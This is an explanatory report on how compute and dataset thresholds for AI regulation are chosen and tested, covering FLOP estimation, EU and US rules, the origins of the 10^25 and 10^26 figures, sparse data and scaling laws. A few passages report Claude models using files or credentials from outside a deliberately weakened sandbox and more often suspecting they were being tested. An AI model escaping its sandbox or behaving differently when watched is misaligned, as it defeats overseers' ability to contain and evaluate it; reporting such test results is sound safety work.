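# Choosing compute or dataset thresholds for AI regulation when few model generations exist

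## What are compute and dataset thresholds?

A compute threshold is a legal rule that applies to artificial intelligence (AI) models based on the amount of arithmetic used to train them. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures the errors, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce those errors. For a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, the examples are mostly text, split into fragments called tokens that are often about as long as a short word. A dataset threshold applies to models based on the amount, type or quality of their training data. A developer whose model meets either kind of threshold takes on duties that other developers don't have.

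The European Union has a compute threshold in force, and California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own. The US federal government had one from October 2023 until January 2025. None of these rules applies based on dataset size alone, although the federal rule set a much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

Compute is a practical measure for legislators because a developer can work it out before the model exists, whereas the model's capabilities can only be tested afterwards. Large training runs need planning and reserved chips, so EU law expects developers to know in advance whether they will cross the threshold. Choosing the threshold is harder than working out whether a model will cross it.

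### Counting the arithmetic

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. A compute threshold in law applies only to this total.

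The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a threshold of 10^26 is one order of magnitude above 10^25 and lets a developer use ten times as much compute before reaching it. The two numbers look almost the same on the page, so readers can easily miss how much changes when legislators replace one with the other.

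There are two standard ways to estimate the total, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain both. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the top speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that top speed the chips actually reached. The other starts from the model:

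C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6PD operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. (Researchers often write N for parameters and call this the 6ND formula.) For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter is used to process every token.

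"Model A", a language model in the Commission's list of examples, has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission lists no hardware for this model, but its developer could have used 500 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip with a top speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 50% utilisation, 500 of these chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second. After three and a half days (about 302,000 seconds), the total would again be about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

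I chose the running time to make the two agree. Real records need not be so obliging.

 

Model H on the same list has one billion parameters. The Commission estimates its compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 370,000 hours of H100 time and an assumed utilisation of 50%. For 6 × P × D to give the same total, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, but no other model on the list had more than 36 trillion. If Model H had no more data than the others, the two estimates differ by at least a factor of three. Perhaps utilisation was well below 50%, or perhaps the logged hours covered work that the formula leaves out.

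Running at half their top speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 23 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and nearly eight months to reach 10^26, the main legal thresholds. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* estimates that a 10^25 FLOP training run costs tens of millions of euros.

In the second formula, doubling the tokens doubles the compute, so a compute threshold already reflects dataset size. The Commission considers this an advantage because one number replaces separate limits on parameters and data. But a compute threshold doesn't distinguish between models that reach the same total in different ways. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16.7 trillion tokens uses 10^25 FLOP, and so does one with a trillion parameters trained on a tenth of the data.

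### What crossing the line means

Pistillo and colleagues argue that regulators should use a threshold as an easy-to-apply first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Exceeding the threshold does not show that a model is dangerous.

Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, presumes that a general-purpose model (roughly, one that can do many different tasks competently) has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model with such capabilities is classified as having "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The threshold therefore relies on two inferences, from compute to capability and from capability to risk, and either can be wrong for a particular model.

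The developer can contest the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may attach evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. According to the guidelines, a developer cannot get a very capable model out of the class by pointing to its safeguards, even if they are excellent.

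The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has an equivalent impact, using criteria such as test results and the number of users.

The EU's lower threshold is even less strict. The Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP of training compute, together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, only as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A model built solely to transcribe speech could use 10^24 FLOP without counting as general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model could count even if it used less than 10^23.

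The three American state laws instead make the threshold part of a definition. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026), they all define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

A threshold, like any filter, makes two kinds of mistake: misses, which are models that needed oversight but fell below it, and false alarms, which are models that did not need oversight but fell above it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and it can bring in many more models. Pistillo and colleagues report that only two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, compared with more than 200 in the 2024 data they used.

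A low threshold makes regulators less likely to miss a dangerous model, which could lead to deaths, but more likely to raise false alarms, which lead to some paperwork and testing. Regulators also have limited staff, and one with 200 files may read none of them well. Pistillo and colleagues saw no case for a threshold that low because they judged that smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks. Their judgment depends on what counts as a model that "needed oversight", which the laws define less precisely than their numerical thresholds.

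### Marking danger or marking the frontier

A threshold can be a danger line or a frontier line. A danger line is set where models become able to do some particular harmful thing, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. A frontier line picks out the most advanced models of the day. The argument for a frontier line is that nobody has much experience with the newest models, so those should be examined first.

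A threshold meant to capture models with dangerous abilities and one meant to capture the largest models may start at the same value, but they will diverge. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worrying ability first appears in models trained with 10^25 FLOP, which are also the largest models in existence. A few years later, better methods produce the same ability with 10^24 FLOP, while the leading developers have moved up to 10^26. The right thresholds for the two purposes now differ by a factor of 100.

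The aim of a threshold also determines what counts as an error. In that example, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has the worrying ability but is well behind the leading models. Flagging it is correct if the threshold is meant to catch dangerous models, but a false positive if it is meant to identify the frontier.

The EU's 10^25 threshold mainly serves to identify models at the frontier. The Commission says in its questions and answers that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission explains in its guidelines that it does not take this to mean "a fixed level of capabilities".

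The AI Act still partly treats its threshold as a marker of danger. Under *Recital 111*, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of systemic risk as well as of capability. Article 51 also empowers the Commission to amend the number in response to both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold that marks danger, because the same capability then takes less compute, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise one that marks the frontier, because leading developers can afford more of it. The Act requires the number to reflect "the state of the art", which favours the frontier, though this is easy to miss among the references to risk.

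The American state laws also mix the purposes. They use the vocabulary of frontier AI, but the Illinois law addresses harms defined in absolute terms, including death or injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. Harms of that size are just as serious when the model behind them is two years old.

The federal threshold for biological models was the clearest candidate for one that marks where models become dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2023 comment to the US Treasury, which argued that because thresholds in fields such as biosecurity track an absolute level of risk, they would change less than general ones.

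### The rules and their status

According to Pistillo and colleagues, the first compute threshold in operation was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required developers to report to the government, including on how they protected their training runs and finished models from attack. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The states then acted, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three of their laws as enacted. In Europe, the European Commission enforces the duties with fines from 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

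| Rule | Threshold | Consequence | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; duties to notify, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | Duties apply from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | AI Act; European Commission |
| Commission guidelines, July 2025 | 10^23 FLOP, plus ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Sign that a model is general-purpose; duties on documentation, copyright and a public summary of training data | Current guidance, not binding | European Commission |
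| US Executive Order 14110, general rule | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 | Pistillo and colleagues |
| US Executive Order 14110, biological rule | 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 | Pistillo and colleagues |
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency reports and incident reports; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Enacted September 2025 | Mondaq |
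| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency reports, safety frameworks and incident reports | Enacted December 2025 | Mondaq |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 FLOP | As in California, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 for developers above $500 million in annual revenue | Signed July 2026 | Mondaq |

The revenue test distinguishes a large company from a small one that has trained an equally large model, which a compute threshold cannot do. It places the most expensive duties on firms that can afford them, but revenue has no bearing on how dangerous a model is.

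### Where the numbers came from

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, influenced that year's debate. OpenAI did not publish the model's training compute, so Pistillo and colleagues use an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the research group Epoch AI.

Proposed thresholds soon fell on both sides of that figure. In April 2023, Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that developers report training runs above 10^27 operations. In July, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues proposed a registry for models near and slightly above GPT-4's capabilities. In October, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a moratorium starting at 10^24 operations. The two numerical proposals, made about six months apart, differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because a threshold for reporting can reasonably differ from one for a ban.

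*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, gave the figure of 10^26 as an example. As *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* recounts, the paper described "one simple approach", which was to treat any model above some amount of compute, "for example 10^26 FLOP", as potentially having sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Three months later, the executive order used the same figure. It was roughly five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, and no known model exceeded it. Pistillo and colleagues group the order with proposals to set thresholds above systems already in use, which would cover the next generation of models but not existing ones. This describes where the figure fell, but the government does not appear to have published a calculation behind it, or behind the biological threshold, which was a thousand times lower. The order treated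 both figures as interim, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce replaced them.

California legislators reused the 10^26 threshold in Senate Bill 1047 in 2024 and, in the final version, added a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill, but the later state laws also use 10^26.

During the autumn 2023 negotiations over the EU AI Act, members of the European Parliament wanted stricter rules for the most influential models. According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023), the criteria under discussion included data sample size, number of parameters, computing resources and benchmark performance. Google (2023) told negotiators that thresholds based on compute, training data or user numbers were unsuitable. France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct to what they called "untested norms", and talks broke down on 10 November.

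On 28 November the Spanish presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, circulated a compromise. That text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), set the presumption at 10^26 FLOP. A separate test for reach required at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The covering note mentions both thresholds without explaining either figure.

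Nine days later, the compute threshold was 10^25. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported the change on 7 December, citing the news site Euractiv, which had seen the new text. Business users had become one of several criteria for designating models case by case. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the negotiators had debated values from 10^21 to 10^26.

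There seems to be no public derivation of the tenfold cut from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. The presumption would have covered no known model at the higher threshold, but at the lower one it covered GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Most likely, negotiators wanted the rule to cover the leading models of the day and chose 10^25 because it was the round number just below the compute used to train them. That would be a sensible way to draw a frontier line, but it isn't based on any finding about how a model's abilities change at 10^25 FLOP.

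The Commission's 10^23 FLOP criterion is the best documented of these thresholds and has the mildest consequences. The Commission started from a passage in the Act's preamble that treats models as general-purpose if they have at least a billion parameters and are trained on a large amount of data. It then estimated the compute of eight widely used models of about that size. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission chose 10^23 as typical.

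These examples show how much the threshold depends on which models are chosen. Model A, the only one of the eight below the threshold, has the most parameters. Model C has 600 million parameters, fewer than the billion in the preamble, but is still above 10^23. The Commission first proposed a different threshold, when its examples included several models below 10^23. It changed the threshold after removing those models, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research.

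## How many cases can test a threshold?

To test a threshold against past models, a researcher needs to know how much compute the developer used for each model and whether the model needed oversight. The researcher can then sort the models into four groups (correctly flagged, correctly passed, false alarm or miss), and the sizes of the groups give the threshold's error rates. Epoch AI, whose public database covers more than 3,700 models, lists 33 that developers trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. These provide far fewer than 33 separate tests, because many of the models are closely related and at least one of the two facts is usually missing or a guess.

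### Why related models count for less

Some pairs of product names refer to a single model. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the same way in June, and the 5.1 pair in September. These six product names therefore represent at most three underlying models.

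Counting training runs avoids this. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. But the rule is hard to apply when developers don't reveal what they built on. The list of 33 has separate entries for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built both o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that developers now update their models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified one.

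Even models from separate training runs can be close relatives. One developer's models tend to share code, data and the habits of the same engineers, so if a threshold misjudges one of them, it will probably misjudge the next. Survey statisticians have this problem when they interview several people in each household, whose answers tend to be alike. They calculate an effective sample size, which is the number of unrelated cases that would give an equally precise answer:

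effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and r is the correlation within a family. An r of 0 means that one model's result doesn't help predict the results of others in its family, and an r of 1 means that all models in a family get the same result.

The formula is based on how much an average would vary across repeated samples. Suppose the average is the share of models that a threshold classifies correctly, and v is the variance of a single model's result. With n unrelated models, the variance of the average is v / n. In a family, each model has m − 1 siblings whose results partly repeat its own, and each sibling adds r × v to the numerator. The variance of the average rises to v × (1 + (m − 1) × r) / n. An average over n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) unrelated models would have the same variance.

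If 30 models come from six families of five, and the correlation within each family is r = 0.8, the effective sample size is 30 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about seven. With r = 0.5 it would be ten.

More releases from the same families add little information. If each of the six families grew from five models to 500, the effective sample size would rise only from 7.1 to 7.5. Adding a developer with its own methods would help more than adding a hundred new versions of Claude.

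The real list has 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models. If each developer counts as one family and r is again 0.8, the list is worth about nine independent cases. (The families differ in size, so m here is the size of the family that the average model belongs to, about 4.5.)

The value of 0.8 is only an illustration. Nobody appears to have measured r for frontier models, and it must depend on which result the researcher cares about. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios that mostly couldn't be solved from inside. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and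 Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The three models would be rather different cases for a rule about that behaviour, but they look much more alike for a rule about biological weapons, since Anthropic placed both 5.1 and 5.2 below its higher threshold for such weapons.

The formula also assumes that the families are unrelated, but OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek all released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within a short period. A threshold that had worked well on older models could have failed for all three companies at once. Nine is therefore probably too high for the 33 models on the list, unless r is well below 0.8.

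### How much compute data is missing

The number of known models above each legal threshold varies enormously, and most of the available counts are more than a year old.

| Threshold | Models known or estimated to exceed it | Date of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 | May 2025 | Epoch AI |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, plus 22 that might | About mid-2025 | Epoch AI |
| 10^26 FLOP | At least three: Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 | Mid-2025 list, plus Grok 4 from a September 2026 page | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |

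Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, reported similar totals in April 2025, with about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Their totals come from Epoch AI's estimates, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. They also note that the totals differ from the number of models the law covers. For example, a developer might release a model only in China, and it is unclear whether a video generator such as OpenAI's Sora counts as general-purpose. Sora is one of three video generators among the 33.

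The table has only three models for testing the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American state laws, and xAI made two of them. The third, Claude Opus 4, may be below the threshold, because Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok 4 may also be unusual. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, even though xAI used a record amount of data in its main training run.

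The list for 10^25 FLOP includes no 2026 models and has no figure for Claude Opus 5 or for Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 or 5.2. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic disclosed little about how it built Opus 5. Informal guesses put Mythos 5 near 10^27 FLOP, based on how many chips Anthropic probably had. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. At least one developer had very likely exceeded that by then, but nobody outside the companies can say which.

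Secrecy was already common in earlier years. Epoch AI had a compute figure for 44 of 70 notable base models from 2023. The gaps also vary by developer. When Erben and colleagues wrote their study, DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training, and they based much of their advice to the Commission on limited data and informal conversations with AI company employees. A threshold tested on models with good records is therefore tested mostly on models from developers who publish that information.

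Epoch AI's estimates, where they exist, can be off by more than the gap between two laws' thresholds. According to *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, each record has one of three grades. A "Confident" value should be within a factor of three of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of ten and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 31, each with 90% confidence.

The documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative record, because its estimate relies on second-hand reports about hardware and training time. Dividing and multiplying the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by 31 gives a range from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which starts far below the EU threshold and ends above the American one. This range may be too wide, because the grade reflects whichever of a model's compute, parameters and dataset size is least certain. On the list of 33, Epoch AI rates the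 GPT-4 estimate as "low-precision", one step better than speculative.

The same list has nine high-precision entries, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Eight of the speculative entries, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI took the figure directly from the developer's announcement for only one model, Inflection-2. Even if the estimates are off by at most a factor of three, only those above 3 × 10^25 FLOP are certain to exceed the EU threshold, and 11 of the 25 numerical estimates are that high.

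### Estimating compute from test scores

When developers publish too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, it uses models with known compute to fit a curve showing how scores rise with compute, then finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. Its final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI has estimated the compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o this way.

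Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. An error of that size is respectable for this kind of work, but it put the estimate above the EU threshold when the true figure was below it.

A worse problem for anyone testing a threshold is that some compute figures are estimated from capability tests. A researcher who uses those figures to check whether compute predicts capability will find that it does, even if it doesn't. Epoch AI says to exclude such estimates from any analysis of compute against benchmarks. This is right, but it removes some of the best-known models from the sample.

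Test scores also affected which models got onto the list. Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from seven companies known to have enough hardware, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. To find models from less prominent developers, it searched leaderboards for scores as good as those of the weaker models known to be above 10^25 FLOP. That search could easily miss a mediocre model that a little-known company trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A test of the threshold should count such models as false alarms, so leaving them out makes the threshold look better than it is.

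Regulators may have better numbers because the EU requires developers to notify them about models that reach the threshold. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU and US rules have relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them. Developers also don't have to notify anyone about models below the threshold, including any that the threshold should have caught.

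### What counts as needing oversight?

A disaster would be the most direct evidence that a model needed oversight, but disasters on the scale that the Illinois law addresses are too rare to use for estimating a threshold's error rate. Their absence would also be weak evidence that models didn't need oversight, because a developer may have guarded a dangerous model well, and a rule that worked perfectly would prevent every disaster.

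Researchers therefore have to rely on somebody's judgment of what a model could do. Developers make such judgments under their own safety policies. OpenAI has a "High" level for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" level for models that could open up new ones. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, described in its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

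Governments can also test models, although they publish less and often depend on the developer's cooperation. According to Ansari, Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates models before release by agreement with developers and has no legal power to require testing. The institute tested the model behind Mythos 5.2, as did two outside groups, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

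The table lists some of these judgments by date. The 2025 entries come from the developers' own release documents.

| Date | Model | Judgment | Published compute estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI: "medium" for chemical and biological risk, below "High" | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, low-precision (Epoch AI) |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic: stricter weapons safeguards as a precaution, without deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold for them | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, speculative (Epoch AI) |
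| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI: treated as "High" for biology and chemistry as a precaution | No figure, but probably less than GPT-4.5 (Epoch AI) |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic: CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached | None |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic: CB-2 not reached; tested by the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design | None |

A model's compute and whether it has reached a dangerous level are rarely both available. Compute records are best for models from 2023 and 2024, but the first declarations that a model had reached, or might have reached, a dangerous level date from 2025. By 2026 Anthropic was making firmer declarations about models whose compute nobody outside the company knew.

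Some information about both is available for the three models from 2025, but the result depends on how a researcher treats the precautionary cases. If they count as dangerous, GPT-5 needed oversight and GPT-4.5 did not. GPT-5 probably used less compute, in which case no compute threshold could classify all three models correctly. If precautionary cases don't count, none of the three is a confirmed danger, so there is no dangerous model for a threshold to identify. OpenAI also rewrote its safety framework in April 2025, between the two judgments, so the labels may not be comparable.

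### Who decides, and which models they test

Developers write the criteria for these levels and can revise them. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (August 2026). Models that fall short of a threshold before and after such a change may have been judged by different criteria. A rating can also change because of what a developer has learned since the last one. When it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

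The criteria also leave much to judgment. Anthropic's evidence on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 included an exercise in which teams used the model to write research reports. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier Claude model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but asked what score would have been high enough. Unless that is specified, two developers could record different outcomes for the same results.

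thezvi did dispute Anthropic's judgment on automated AI research. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. That estimate was for a different internal model, although thezvi considers the two reasonably close in capability. A researcher who followed Anthropic would record this case one way, and one who followed thezvi would record it the other.

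Developers have a commercial reason to declare too low a level, since a higher one means costly safeguards and sometimes a delayed release. Caution can lead them to declare too high a level, as with GPT-5, when OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive proof of the capability. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

The tests may also be getting less reliable. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

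The choice of which models to test also introduces bias. EU law requires developers to evaluate models above 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk, but they have no similar duty for most models below it. Medical researchers call this verification bias. If only patients who screen positive get the full examination, the screening seems to miss almost nobody.

Testing mostly above a threshold can make it look much more effective than it is. Suppose there are 20 dangerous models, ten above the threshold and ten below. Evaluators test every model above it and one in ten below, and their tests always work. They will find about 11 dangerous models, ten of them above the threshold, and conclude that it catches 91% of dangerous models when it actually catches half. Testing more models below the threshold would reduce this error. More testing above it wouldn't help, because every model there has already been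 tested.

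## Which measures track capability?

Legislators who don't trust compute could instead use parameter count, which is easy to measure, or training cost, which most people can understand. Benchmark scores are closer to what worries people, and user numbers indicate how many people a failure could reach. Regulators could also ask experts to estimate a model's risk directly, or use effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in training methods. All of these are proxies for the harm a model might do, which nobody can measure well.

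### Comparing the candidates

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, rated 11 measures on seven features. The table gives their ratings for six of the measures.

| Measure | Link to risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before training? | Outside verification | Link to cost | Need for updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
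| Parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High | Medium to high | Medium |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No, but before release | Medium | Medium to high | Low to medium |
| Capability tests, including benchmarks | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No, but before release | Medium | Medium to high | Medium |
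| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No, and only sometimes before release | Medium | Medium | High |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium | Medium to high | Low |

Compute is rated only "medium" for its link to risk, the same as training data and lower than capability tests. It still ranks higher overall because developers can easily calculate it before training, outsiders can check it against records of chip use, and a developer who uses less of it usually gets a weaker model.

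How much the timing matters depends on the duty. If a law requires a developer to protect a model from theft during training, the measure has to be available before training starts, which rules out test scores and user numbers. If the duty begins at release, the developer can test the finished model first, so compute loses much of its advantage.

Heim and Koessler call the table a "first-pass ranking", and some of its ratings are much better supported than others. Anyone can apply the formulas to check that compute is easy to calculate. Heim and Koessler also give figures for the link between compute and cost, though these come almost directly from multiplying compute by a rental price. For the link to risk, they cite experiments on how compute affects prediction error and studies of how error relates to capability, but they have no comparable data on harm. The ratings for circumvention,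 verification and updates are mostly judgments.

Some ratings are also debatable on the paper's own terms. The paper rates risk estimates "high" for their link to risk. A good estimate is closely linked to risk almost by definition, but the paper says experts struggle to produce good ones because there is little historical data and a huge number of possible scenarios. It also rates capability tests "medium" for ease of measurement, although the text describes them as difficult to measure.

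Parameter count tracks capability poorly because developers can change it without changing the model's abilities much. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can have a very large total without being correspondingly capable. Pruning, which removes parameters after training, can shrink the total while leaving the model nearly as capable.

Training cost isn't one of the 11 measures. Heim and Koessler treat a link to cost as a desirable feature of other measures, because it keeps the burden on developers who can afford it. They estimate that renting chips would cost about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run, excluding staff and experiments. The European Commission puts the smaller run at tens of millions of euros. A law with a cost threshold would therefore have to specify which costs count and at what prices.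 A fixed threshold would also correspond to more compute every year as chips improved.

Effective compute is meant to account for better methods. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using methods that need only a quarter as much compute as a reference model's methods to reach the same performance. The model's effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. But this value depends on how performance is measured. The new methods might be four times as efficient at predicting text and ten times as efficient at writing code, which would give the same model two different values. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute highly promising but recommend against using it in regulation until there is a standard way to measure it.

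### From compute to risk

The argument for using compute is that more compute reduces a model's prediction error, models with less error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier.

Researchers call the first link a scaling law. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its prediction error, or loss, is larger when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form of the law:

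L = h + c / C^γ

L is the loss and C is training compute. The constant h is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers find h, c and γ by training several models of different sizes in the same way and fitting a curve to the results.

If γ is 0.05 (a value chosen for illustration), using ten times as much compute reduces the removable part of the error, c / C^γ, by about 11%, and halving it requires about a million times as much. The improvement is slow but regular, so developers can plan expensive training runs with some confidence.

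The link between training compute and error is the best supported because researchers can test it by varying compute while holding the method fixed. But the constants in the fitted curve apply only to that method. A developer with cleaner data or a better design can reach the same error with less compute.

The second link is weaker because loss is an average over all kinds of text. A model could become much better at chemistry while its average error hardly changed, since most text isn't about chemistry. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, although Heim and Koessler note that further scaling reversed this in some cases.

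Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly while the error falls smoothly. If a task has ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 82% of the time. Someone who looked only at completed tasks would see a sudden jump. A legislator setting a danger threshold would want to know where that jump occurs, but couldn't tell from the loss curve alone.

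The third link, from capability to risk, has the least evidence. Harm depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether the same model helps defenders more than attackers, and how well hospitals, banks and governments cope. It also depends on accidents. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but people trust it with more important work, and Heim and Koessler say there is no data to show which effect is larger.

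Compute can be a weak predictor of risk even if each of the three links between them is fairly strong. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors at each step were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The real correlations are unknown.

### Fitting test scores to compute

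Because a legal threshold applies to every developer, studies that compare models from different developers are more relevant than scaling laws, each of which describes one way of building models.

David Owen published an early study of this kind in 2024. As Ruan and colleagues describe it, Owen pooled public models from different families and fitted curves relating compute to benchmark performance. The curves were S-shaped because scores must stay between 0 and 100%. Pooling assumes that every family gets about the same benefit from a given amount of compute.

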